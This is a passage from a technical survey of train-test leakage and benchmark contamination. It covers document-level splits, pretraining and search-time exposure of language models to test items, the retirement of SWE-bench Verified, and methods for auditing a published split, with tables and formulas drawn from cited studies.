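In Natural Questions, about 32.5% of test questions repeat a training question, 31.1% repeat only an answer, and 36.4% repeat neither. Weighting each system's scores on these three groups by their shares gives 50.8 for FiD and 35.4 for T5-11B, within about a point of their published totals. Repeated questions account for about 71% of T5-11B's total and 46% of FiD's. If only 10% of a user's questions repeated a training question and another 30% repeated just an answer, the expected scores would be 42.3 for FiD and 20.0 for T5-11B, widening the gap from 15 points to 22.

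Scoring samples with and without shared answers separately can also reverse a ranking. In the database-translation benchmark of Grynets and colleagues, the faulty first split had 264 test samples whose reference answer also occurred in training. On those, the program that copies the most similar training answer scored 0.267, and the agent with all its features scored 0.158. On the other 103 samples, the agent scored 0.147 and the copying program 0.109. The agent's memory of past translations raised its score by 0.023 on the shared samples and by 0.002 on the rest, and the second gain was well within the margin of error.

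Overlapping samples may simply be easier, so a gap between the two scores does not prove that a model memorised anything. The remedy is to score a model that never trained on the benchmark as well. If A is the trained model and B the untrained one, the advantage due to overlap is roughly

(A_overlap − A_rest) − (B_overlap − B_rest).

Suppose a model trained on the training split scores 80 on the overlapping test samples and 60 on the rest, while a model not trained on that split scores 55 and 50. The estimated advantage from the overlap is then 20 − 5, or 15 points. This estimate assumes that the overlapping samples are easier by the same amount for both models, and that the second model did not learn the same facts in pretraining.

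*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) shows why it matters to compare against a model that was not trained on the benchmark. In its biology benchmark, the measurement that a model has to judge in a test sample sometimes also appears as evidence in the training data. This affected 0.6% of test samples in one domain, 10.1% in another and 53.2% in a third. Removing those samples did not change the ranking of the seven models. Models that had never trained on the benchmark also did better on the overlapping samples, and in the third domain, removing the overlap changed their scores more than it changed those of some trained models.

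Only the second domain showed a pattern consistent with memorisation, with trained models doing better on the overlapping samples and untrained models doing worse. The difference was about 0.004 in the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. An overlap of 53% therefore mattered less than one of 10%, so the percentage alone is a poor guide to how much overlap affects scores.

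A benchmark maker can mark overlapping samples with fairly little work. A few lines of code can compare normalised answers, and software that links names to Wikipedia entries can find repeated people and places. To find shared annotators, the maker only needs to keep annotator identifiers. Reworded questions take more work to find, because automatic methods miss some copies and flag false ones, but annotating a random sample of the test set, as Lewis and colleagues did, is enough to estimate how common they are. Benchmark makers should also publish the number of samples and source documents behind each score, because a score on a small subset without overlap can have a wide margin of error.

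## Pages the model has already read

A document-level split determines only which of a benchmark's own samples developers may train on. Even if the Harrow Bridge article is in the test set, a model's web pretraining data probably includes it, perhaps in several revisions and on a mirror site. The data may also include the test questions, if the benchmark's makers put them online before the model's developers collected it.

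*Excess Separability* (2026) lists four kinds of exposure, which do not help a model equally: the test item word for word, a paraphrase of it, the source document without the questions, and later discussion of the benchmark. Test items also reach the web in several ways. According to *Infini-gram mini* (2025), some benchmarks take their items from the web, some supply items for later benchmarks or online quizzes, and some have items that blogs and papers quote as examples. For most of the affected items, the web corpora contained both the question and the answer.

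### Which revisions a model has read

Developers often publish a training cutoff, the date when they stopped collecting data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested whether that date describes what a model has learned from one source. They took the 5,000 most edited English Wikipedia pages, fetched one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well different models predicted each version. Their measure was perplexity. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

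PP = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ),

which is low when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. They used the first 512 tokens of each page, dropped the lowest and highest 2.5% of values in each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because the pages as they stood then are closest to what the model learned.

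| Model | Wikipedia copy that the developers included | Month of lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | March 2020, three times over | March 2020 |
| RedPajamas | March 2023 | mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None, and they excluded wikipedia.org | around January 2020 |

To explain the mismatches, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data. For each page, they retrieved the ten most similar documents and compared them with every monthly version of the page. They counted a document as a copy if changing at most 20% of its characters would make it match one of those versions. In RedPajamas, over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Web crawls had picked up old revisions and copies on other sites, which also explains how FalconRW learned Wikipedia pages even though its training data left out Wikipedia's own site.

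Deduplication had not removed these copies. In C4, a web corpus, it had deleted repeated three-sentence passages, but two documents were identical except for spaces and line breaks. RedPajamas still contained exact duplicates after paragraph-level deduplication. Removing the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia from Pythia's data moved its effective cutoff earlier, because older revisions from the crawl then carried more weight.

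The models in this study are old. The most edited pages are also probably among the most copied, so an obscure article may have left far fewer traces. Low perplexity on a page doesn't prove that a model can answer questions about it. But the study shows that excluding a site or choosing one dated copy of it doesn't determine which revisions a model was trained on.

### Reading the page and reading the question

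Training on a page can teach a model the answers to questions it has never seen. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found multiple-choice gains after training models on only the invented documents, not the questions. Larger models gained more, and ordinary web text produced no gain. The weakest gains came from structured lists of each event's facts, although the models memorised most of those lists. Varied documents about the same events worked better. This suggests that an article helps a model more when its facts also appear in news stories and blog posts than when the same article is copied across many mirror sites. However, there were far fewer lists than documents, so each list was repeated more often in training, which makes the comparison less clear.

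Much of that gain did not come from the particular facts, as the earlier comparison of held-out events showed. Other evidence on source pages is thin. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a search for 13-token runs that occur in both a training corpus and the items of 12 benchmarks. The items included their reading passages but not their answers, so a match could come from the passage alone. Removing the matching material changed the accuracy of three models by no more than the usual variation between training runs, which is reassuring only about verbatim overlap.

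Researchers have studied exposure to the test items themselves more closely. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites an experiment that added test sentences and their translations to the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models' translation scores rose well above their real ability, especially for the larger model and for languages with little training text. What a model learns from an item may not extend far beyond it. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers added items to the training data from WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired questions with nearly identical wording but opposite answers. Models trained on one question of a pair did not do better on the other.

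Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found gains that did spread. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem as a test item, or a more general one, in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in the CodeForces test set. Common filters would have removed few of these duplicates.

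| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared run of 13 words or tokens (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash at 0.8 with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All the tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates are probably low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the corpus, which would have removed many of the easier matches. Filtering can also miss exact copies. One of Olmo's training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

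Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Fine-tuning on similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed accuracy. When they mixed in duplicates at a rate of 4 per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. They call this rate natural because they estimated it from real training data, but they found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. The result therefore shows how much contamination at that rate could raise MuSR scores, not how much it has raised them. Some of the 20-point gain may come from the worked solutions, which a stronger model had written, since a better teacher model raised accuracy further.

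Paraphrasing test items can show whether a model remembers their wording. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each model's accuracy on the original wording of an item with its accuracy on a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both. Testing the same model on both versions avoids comparing older models with newer ones, which are more capable and also more likely to have trained on the item. If the title is accurate and contamination rarely changes the order of models, rankings are more trustworthy than scores.

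The method cannot detect that a model has read the source page, however, because facts learned there help with either wording.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks. In each, a model has to fix a reported problem in one of 12 public Python projects, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

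To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the task's description and the exact change to the code. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

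In one case the information seems to have come from a source document. The hidden tests for a task from the Django project required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django added the parameter in about version 4.1, as the project's release notes state. No split of the 500 tasks could have prevented this, because the release notes were public.

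OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected by contamination. Its main figure is that, of 138 tasks an earlier model had not solved consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions that could make correct solutions fail. Contamination can help a model pass these flawed tasks, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that a correct but different solution would fail.

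OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probes found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no case of a model reproducing a complete fix from memory. OpenAI later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither retirement shows how many points contamination added to scores.

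### One benchmark's training page in another's test set

Developers often fine-tune a model on the training partitions of several benchmarks. Each benchmark may have a sound document-level split, but the splits are usually independent. If two benchmarks draw on the same Wikipedia articles and each puts 80% of them in training, an article in one benchmark's test set has an 80% chance of being in the other's training set. With three other such benchmarks, the chance that the article is in at least one of their training sets is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Copying an existing benchmark's assignments, as VitaminC did with FEVER's, prevents this for one pair, but few benchmarks do this.

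Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022), in *How Train–Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, measured the effect of overlapping queries between search engine benchmarks. Developers commonly trained on MS MARCO (367,013 queries) and its extension ORCAS (another 10 million), then tested on Robust04, which uses a collection of older news articles. The researchers used a language model to find training queries close in meaning to each test topic, then checked the closest matches by hand. They found near-duplicate queries for 172 of the 250 topics (69%).

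They trained models on sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples, each pairing a query with a relevant or irrelevant document. In one series, 1,000 examples came from the near-duplicate queries. In a second, 1,000 came from the test topics themselves, as a presumed upper limit. A third series had no overlap. The number of leaked examples stayed fixed as the sets grew, so their share fell from 100% to 0.8%. The researchers repeated this with the 50 topics of a newer test, Common Core 2018, using 200 leaked examples.

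The score is nDCG@10, which rewards a system for putting relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. In its simplest form, with relᵢ for the relevance of the result at position i,

DCG@10 = Σᵢ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

and nDCG@10 divides this by the value for the best possible order. The table gives the scores with the training size chosen separately for each model by cross-validation.

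| Model | Robust04, no overlap | Robust04, similar queries | Robust04, test topics | Common Core 2018, no overlap | Common Core 2018, similar queries | Common Core 2018, test topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.478 | 0.417 | 0.448 | 0.445 |
| monoBERT | 0.394 | 0.373 | 0.396 | 0.364 | 0.380 | 0.366 |
| PACRR | 0.382 | 0.364 | 0.391 | 0.376 | 0.406 | 0.393 |
| Duet | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.224 | 0.285 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
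| KNRM | 0.194 | 0.214 | 0.309 | 0.201 | 0.256 | 0.238 |

On Robust04, similar queries lowered the scores of four of the five models. On Common Core 2018, they raised the scores of all five, by 0.016 to 0.055. Fröbe and colleagues suggest that the age of the documents explains the difference, since Robust04's articles date from 1989 to 1996 and the MS MARCO pages from a crawl in 2018. Most of the changes were not statistically significant. On Common Core 2018, every model scored lower in the setting meant to give an upper limit than it did with similar queries, which suggests that a good part of the variation is noise.

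Small effects can still change a ranking. KNRM beat Duet on Robust04 when only KNRM was trained with similar queries, but lost when neither was. In real training the leaked share would be much smaller than in the experiment. The search found 3,960 candidate queries for Robust04 among more than 10 million, or about 0.04%, a twentieth of the lowest share tested.

This is evidence about repeated queries, because the two collections contain different documents. It is weak evidence about two benchmarks that ask different questions about the same article, where the model trains on facts from that article, as in the earlier examples of sibling questions.

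### Looking up the answer during the test

A search agent is a language model that can query the web and open pages before it answers. It can find the test page, or the test question with its answer, even if neither was in its training data.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three Perplexity agents on three public benchmarks. They marked a question as contaminated if an agent retrieved a web address containing both the benchmark's name and "huggingface", the name of a site where researchers share datasets. By this measure, about 3.4% of the questions were contaminated in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert-written questions. The share was about 1% for SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and 2% to 4% for GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

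On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent scored more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the others, and another scored more than 20 points higher. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, it would lower the score on the whole exam by only about half a point, because few questions were contaminated.

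Blocking one site left other copies available. In a further test, the agents could retrieve only pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, but still well above those without search. Some of the drop from unrestricted search probably comes from losing later pages that quote or discuss the questions. The filter depends on publication dates that can be missing or wrong, and it removes useful new pages unrelated to the benchmark. It still allows access to the pages the questions were written from, if those pages are older than the benchmark.

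In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished between an agent finding a benchmark question online and finding its answer. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches are fully visible, on six sets of medical questions. A program looked for suspicious web addresses, then measured the longest run of characters that a retrieved page shared with the question. A language model judged whether the page also gave the answer. The table shows the agent's accuracy on three of the benchmarks, with the number of questions in brackets.

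| What the agent retrieved | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suspicious address | 92.8% (872) | 90.2% (533) | 37.6% (1,456) |
| Only suspicious addresses | 88.0% (351) | 84.4% (934) | 44.3% (971) |
| Question text without the answer | 68.8% (16) | 61.7% (115) | none |
| The answer | 95.7% (23) | 97.5% (324) | 72.7% (22) |
| Question text at one step, the answer at another | 100% (11) | 90.2% (183) | 100% (1) |

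Finding the answer helped the agent, but accuracy was lower when it found only the question, probably because it searched longer on harder questions. Wang and colleagues count source passages as question text, but their program matches the question's wording. It would miss a source article that gives the same facts in different words, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reading the source page.

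The reported inflation of scores is up to 4%. This appears to be the gap between the agent's 24.8% accuracy on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and its 20.8% accuracy on those with no suspicious address. The agent found the answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may be because the questions with no suspicious address are harder.

The effect was probably larger on MedMCQA, where the agent found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions and answered about 95% of those 507 correctly. Search raised its overall accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%. If it would have answered 72.5% of those 507 questions correctly without search, finding the answers accounts for about 5 of the 15 points gained.

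Exposure also depends on where an agent searches. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, though it scored 97% without search and 99% with it. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, opened no such pages for MedQA. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Valyu opened such pages for 78% of questions.

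Whether opening the source page counts as contamination depends on the task. If a benchmark tests whether an agent can find information, the agent should open the Harrow Bridge article, and only opening a copy of the question with its answer spoils the test. If the benchmark tests reasoning without the article, opening either one spoils the test. Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of documents, which lets the benchmark's makers leave out copies of the questions and decide whether to include the source pages.

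### Pages written after the cutoff

The usual remedy for pretraining contamination is to write questions about pages that appeared after the model's training cutoff. This works only if the cutoff is accurate, which Kaffee and Johnson, in *Evaluations Using Wikipedia without Data Contamination*, point out that outsiders cannot verify for closed models. The pretraining cutoff may also not apply to later stages of training, and a test based on pages newer than one model's cutoff can predate the cutoffs of its successors.

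Training a model further on older text does not remove what it learned from newer text. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained a separate small model for each year from 2011 to 2022, using news and Wikipedia pages as they stood at the end of that year. They also trained the 2022 model further on an earlier year's data, a common way to adapt a model to a period. The adapted models still predicted the names of national leaders well before those leaders took office, and "COVID-19" before the pandemic. Only the models trained from scratch lacked this knowledge. They had 117 million parameters and scored close to chance on several standard benchmarks. Training a large model this way would require far more dated text.

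A new page can also contain old facts. If someone creates an article about the Harrow Bridge next month, its opening date is still 1911, and local history sites may have given that date for years. Kirchenbauer and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by asking a strong model each question twice, with and without the document, and keeping for their accuracy tests only the questions it could not answer without it. Benchmark makers can use the same check to estimate how much a model already knows. If a is the accuracy without the page and g the accuracy from guessing, the share of questions whose answers the model knows is roughly

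k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

A model that answers 35% of four-option questions correctly without the page is answering about 13% of them from memory, or (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.75, if it guesses the rest. This estimate is too high if the wording of the options gives some answers away. Removing the questions that one model can answer without the page makes the test harder for that model than for others, so it is fairer to remove those that at least one of several models can answer without it.

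New revisions of old pages are easier to collect than new pages, but most of their text is old. A question about a new revision is new only if its answer changed. Even then, a model that remembers the earlier answer can score lower, as can happen when revisions of one page are on both sides of a split. Such questions therefore suit a test like VitaminC better than an estimate of how well a model reads unfamiliar pages. A recent timestamp also doesn't guarantee new content, because an edit may restore an earlier version or add a fact that has been on other sites for years.

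### Private tests and invented documents

Keeping test questions private stops them from entering web corpora, but it does not help if the model was trained on the pages they were written from. The questions also may not stay private. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both require users to request access on Hugging Face, yet Han and colleagues found open copies that other users had uploaded. Some of those users had removed the canary string, a marker developers can use to exclude a file from training. Anyone who tests a model through a company's servers also has to send the company the questions.

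Secrecy also means that only a test's owners can check its questions for faults. OpenAI was able to audit the public part of SWE-bench Pro, and found that many of the tasks were faulty.

Newly written documents about invented events avoid the problem of source pages the model has already read, because no earlier text contains their facts. But the documents can still resemble each other. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave the generating model unusual words and a year for each event to make the stories differ, but they still got many duplicate questions, and they suspect that documents about different events overlap more than they intended. A model can then learn the generator's habits from one set of invented documents and use them on another. The documents also stop being new once they are online. Kirchenbauer and colleagues released the code that produces them, so others can generate a new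 set for each test.

### Testing on editors' decisions

Kaffee and Johnson propose building benchmarks from the work of Wikipedia's editors as well as their articles. Editors resolve contradictions between sources, discuss whether to delete articles and judge whether text is neutral. A benchmark could ask a model to make the same judgements and compare its answers with the editors'. The records of these decisions already exist, so no one has to label new data, and Kaffee and Johnson say developers typically don't train on them. They also recommend using good articles written after the cutoff.

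The proposal includes no experiment, and it leaves some contamination in place. Discussions and edit histories are public, so developers can add them to their training data at any time. A model may also be able to infer the outcome of a decision from the article itself. For example, a model trained on the current Harrow Bridge article could predict whether editors kept a change by recalling whether the change is still there. Using only decisions made after the training cutoff would prevent this, as long as the cutoff is reliable. The benchmark would measure editorial judgement, so it could not replace a test of reading or factual knowledge.

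## Judging a published split

A reviewer who has a benchmark's files can check much of its split without help from its makers. It makes sense to read the documentation first, then compare the files, and train models last, because the later steps take more work and the earlier ones show what to test.

### The stated unit and the revision policy

The paper should state which unit was kept entirely on one side of the split. "We split the data 80/20" usually means a sample-level split. If documents change over time, "We split by document" is not enough, because the reviewer also needs to know which identifier defined a document and what happened to its revisions. The worst case is a release with no source identifiers, because nobody can then check the split.

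This is common. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced the origins of all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard collection for testing programs that classify time series such as heartbeats or sensor readings. For each one, they asked what would be new in real use, such as a patient or a recording, and whether the test set was new in that respect.

| Finding | Datasets |
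|---|---|
| At least one test series is identical to a training series | 17 |
| No identical series, but training and test share a source | 24 |
| Too little information to check | 65 |
| Different periods of the same ongoing process | 7 |
| Sources kept separate | 7 |
| Series generated by a program, so not assessed this way | 8 |

The test set depends on the training set in 41 datasets, and for another 65 this can't be determined. AI agents drafted and cross-checked these findings, and the researchers decided the disputed cases, so a few entries may be wrong.

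What counts as a shared source depends on the task. The test set should contain new people if the task is recognising hand movements, and new recordings of the people in the training set if the task is identifying people. The archive has one dataset of each kind from the same five volunteers, and neither is split correctly. The movement dataset has all five people in both the training and test sets, and the identification dataset divides repetitions from a single recording session between them.

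Swelam and colleagues measured the effect of the identical series with MiniRocket, a fast and widely used classifier.

| Dataset | Test series also in training | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 67 of 180 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Crop | 2,753 of 16,800 | 0.992 | 0.722 |
| Worms | 10 of 77 | 1.000 | 0.701 |
| ElectricDevices | 208 of 7,711 | 0.365 | 0.752 |
| Strawberry | 1 of 370 | 0.000 | 0.986 |

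If the copied series would otherwise have been as hard to classify as the rest, copies add 4.4 points to overall accuracy on Crop and 3.9 on Worms. They add only 0.3 on PowerCons, which has the largest share of copies, because MiniRocket gets nearly everything right there anyway. In ElectricDevices and Strawberry, some test series have a different label from their training copies, so a classifier that remembers the training label gets them wrong. When the researchers removed the duplicates from training and retrained MiniRocket, test accuracy fell on several datasets.

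The count of 41 includes some trivial cases. In 12 of the 17 datasets with identical series, the copies make up less than 3% of the test set. For the 24 datasets with shared sources, Swelam and colleagues did not estimate the effect on accuracy.

Documentation alone cannot show whether the files follow the stated rule. iHarmony4 is a benchmark for programs that adjust the colours of an object pasted into a photograph. Its makers altered the colours of one object in each real photograph, and a model has to restore the original. One photograph can supply several altered images, and the makers wrote that no photograph would appear in both the training and test sets. Buljić and Muminović (2026), in *Only Means Only*, found 1,399 photographs that appear in both.

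### Intersecting the group keys

Buljić and Muminović found the shared photographs by extracting the photograph's identifier from each file name and comparing the identifiers in the training and test sets. The shared photographs account for 1,822 of the 7,404 test images, or 24.6%. A search for identical files would have missed this overlap because each altered image is a different file.

For each identifier in a release (page, revision, template, annotator and date), a reviewer can calculate the share of test samples whose identifier also occurs in training. A count of shared identifiers can mislead if a few of them account for many samples.

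*KinyaMed* shows why one clean identifier is not enough. Its rows are patients' complaints in the Rwandan language Kinyarwanda, labelled by urgency. For the split that held out whole families of rows, the manifest, a file describing the split, recorded these figures:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Families in both training and test | 0 |
| Test rows with exact text in training | 0 |
| Phrases in both training and test | 50 |
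| Test rows whose phrase also occurs in training | 114,321 (100%) |

Both zeros were correct, and they were the only figures anyone read. The project's developer later counted 13 facts that the project had recorded correctly or could easily have checked, but that nobody noticed until something unrelated drew attention to them. No check written for the purpose had caught any of them. A test that stops the build when the overlap is above zero is therefore safer than recording the overlap in a file.

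The check can also fail silently. One of the project's scripts could not parse a table after its format changed, and counted it as having no problems. Similarly, comparing "1042" with "page_1042" finds no overlap regardless of the split. A reviewer can test the script by copying a few training samples into the test file and confirming that it flags them.

A test set that shares no identifiers with the training set can still share documents with it, because one document may have two identifiers. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) uses a 950-row benchmark for judging translations of problems into formal code. None of the benchmark's problem identifiers occur in training, yet 298 rows (31.4%) repeat a training row's problem statement word for word. The problems had received new identifiers when the researchers built the data in two passes. The overlap raised the overall score by only 0.006.

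### Searching for copies

The next step is to compare the documents' contents, first with exact hashes and then with containment or another measure of partial overlap. A bad result is a large share of test samples with a copy in training, such as the 35% that Larson and Leach found in RVL-CDIP. Reading some of the matched pairs before drawing conclusions can show whether the shared text reveals the answer and whether the labels agree.

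When a reviewer checks a sample of test items by hand and finds no copies, the true rate of copies may still be above zero. Lonkar recommends the rule of three, which says that if n independent checks find nothing, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean checks the limit is 1%, or up to 100 copies in a test set of 10,000 items. If several of the checked items come from one document, the checks aren't independent and the limit is higher.

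A search that finds no duplicates across a split does not show that the training and test sets come from separate sources. Swelam and colleagues found no exact copies across the split in the UCR archive's Yoga dataset, which consists of video frames of two actors. But each training frame closely resembles one in the test set, at a median distance of 2.09, compared with 23.8 for random pairs. In KinyaMed, a patient's phrase and a relative's phrase for the same complaint share too few words for any reasonable threshold to link them. One such pair has a Jaccard similarity of 0.40 between its sets of words, well below the project's near-duplicate threshold of 0.85. These pairs can be identified only from the author's records.

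Images from one source can also share a background or a camera without being copies. *CropCop* (2026) describes a benchmark of plant photographs in 120 classes. The paper replaces an older split because 3,233 pairs of duplicates crossed it. The new split has no known duplicates crossing it, but a classifier that saw only the image borders still reached 23.7% accuracy on it, far above chance.

### A nearest-neighbour baseline

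A nearest-neighbour program only copies labels from the training set, so its score measures how well copying alone works. It is a bad sign for the split if the program nearly matches or beats the published models, as it did on the faulty first split by Grynets and colleagues.

A reviewer can learn more by scoring test samples that repeat training text separately from the rest. On the random split of Gupta's purchase records, the nearest-neighbour program was 53.0% accurate on repeated item descriptions and 29.2% accurate on new ones in California. In Washington, it was 95.9% and 73.9% accurate. The overall accuracy doesn't show these gaps of more than 20 points.

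Repeated texts also set a limit on the score. Suppose "gloves" appears ten times in a dataset, seven times under one code and three times under another. A program that sees only the text has to give the same answer each time, so it can get at most seven right. If n(t, c) is the number of rows with text t and code c, and N is the total number of rows, no such program can exceed

ceiling = (1/N) Σₜ max_c n(t, c).

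Gupta calculated that a text-only model can score at most 79.4% on the most detailed codes in California and 98.4% in Washington. If a paper reports 85% for a text-only model on the California data, the model must have used other information, or the researchers used different rows or counted differently.

A high nearest-neighbour score is acceptable when users will repeat the training items as often as the test set does. A low score does not rule out leakage, because a larger model may use similarities between samples in ways that copying a label cannot. The nearest-neighbour program can also miss closely related samples if its measure of similarity is poor.

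### Redrawing the split

If the earlier checks suggest a coarser unit, the reviewer can redraw the split with that unit and retrain the same model. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) did this in *Refnd* for the task of predicting how strongly peptides (short chains of amino acids) inhibit a bacterium. Many of their 11,059 peptides are slight variants of one another. They compared a random split with two that try to keep similar peptides together, one made with MMseqs2, a standard clustering program, and the other with their own software, Refnd. They scored the model by the correlation between predicted and measured potency, averaged over ten splits of each kind.

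| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2 clusters | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

A drop like this is a warning, as was the fall from 0.83 to 0.72 in Gurov's study of lines of code, but the change in ranking matters more here. The neural network leads clearly on the random split, while the linear model is slightly ahead on the Refnd split. A reader who chose the network for its random-split score might have gained nothing on new peptide families.

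Redrawing a split once is not enough, because scores vary from split to split. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) compares random splits of image patches with splits that keep all the patches of one scene together. With five random seeds, the mean AUROC was 0.916 for random splits and 0.899 for grouped ones. With 30 seeds, the means were closer, at 0.913 and 0.903, and the random split scored higher for only 20 of the seeds. If the type of split made no difference, a result at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten.

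### Scoring test items by their similarity to training

A reviewer can also keep the split, group the test samples by their similarity to the closest training sample, and score each group separately. This needs only the model's existing predictions. Lavertu and colleagues did this for one of their random splits, measuring similarity by the share of matching amino acids.

| Closest training peptide | Test peptides | Linear model | Neural network |
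|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50% identical | 231 | 0.448 | 0.498 |
| At least 80% identical | 1,494 | 0.631 | 0.729 |

The test set has more than six times as many close relatives of training peptides as distant ones, so the linear model's overall correlation of about 0.6 mostly describes performance on close relatives. For the 231 distant peptides, the correlation is 0.448, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.55, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. The interval would be wider if many of the 231 belong to the same families.

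A lower score on distant peptides could be due to the model's unfamiliarity with them or to their difficulty, since they may be harder for any model. Correlation also falls when the true values in a band vary less, even if the prediction errors are the same size, so the average error is worth reporting too.

Comparing similar questions reduces the problem. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines benchmarks of questions about tissue images, including one with 92.3% case overlap with training data. Within the same cancer type or question category, a model was 3 to 8 points more accurate on questions about cases in its training data. That is better evidence of leakage than an overall accuracy gap, although these cases may still differ from new ones in other ways.

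### Why a lower score does not prove leakage

Regrouping a dataset may change the mix of samples in the test set as well as the overlap. When Grynets and colleagues regrouped their samples, the number of distinct reference answers in the test set fell from 236 to 118, although the number of samples hardly changed. The training set can also become less varied, because whole families of documents move to the test set. Lavertu and colleagues gave every split the same number of training peptides, so training set size can't explain differences in scores between splits, but the Refnd training sets may still cover fewer kinds of peptide.

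In the iHarmony4 audit, the mix of test images made the evidence for memorisation look stronger than it was. Two published models, DoveNet and Harmonizer, had errors 2.0 and 5.0 times lower on test images that share a photograph with the training set than on the rest. But the benchmark combines four collections, and 99% of the shared images come from one of them, HCOCO, compared with 44% of the other test images. Within HCOCO the ratios were only 1.5 and 1.6. After Buljić and Muminović also matched images by the size of the altered object, they could no longer detect a difference for either model.

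Removing the shared images made the gap between the two models 2.3 times smaller. As a control, they removed about the same number of randomly chosen HCOCO images, and the gap became about 4 times smaller. The change in the mix of images was therefore more than enough to explain the first result. They then retrained both models with and without the shared photographs, but the results were too noisy to show whether the sharing helped.

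A test set can differ from the training set without any leakage. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) examines a set of children's chest X-rays with a fixed test partition. No test image had a near-duplicate in training, yet a classifier could tell training images from test images with an AUC of 0.697. When the researchers shuffled the partition labels, the AUC fell to 0.503, about chance. A reviewer can train a similar classifier to tell the old test set from the new one, to see whether regrouping has changed the mix of examples.

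The evidence for leakage is strongest when scores are lower on a split by source document than on a random split, and the drop holds over many redraws with the same training size and label mix. A model that never trained on the benchmark should also score about the same on both kinds of test set.

### An audit with numbers

A hypothetical benchmark has 12,000 questions on local history. Its makers wrote five questions about each of 2,400 saved wiki articles and put 480 of the articles, with their 2,400 questions, in the test set. The paper reports 67.9% accuracy for its best model on a "document-level split".

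The paper says that the team collected articles in March and June, but doesn't give a policy for handling revisions. The files identify articles only by revision ID, and no ID appears in both training and test. The reviewer looks up the page IDs and finds that the 2,400 saved articles come from 2,000 pages, 400 of which the team saved twice. For 128 test articles, the other version is in training, which exposes 640 test questions to leakage.

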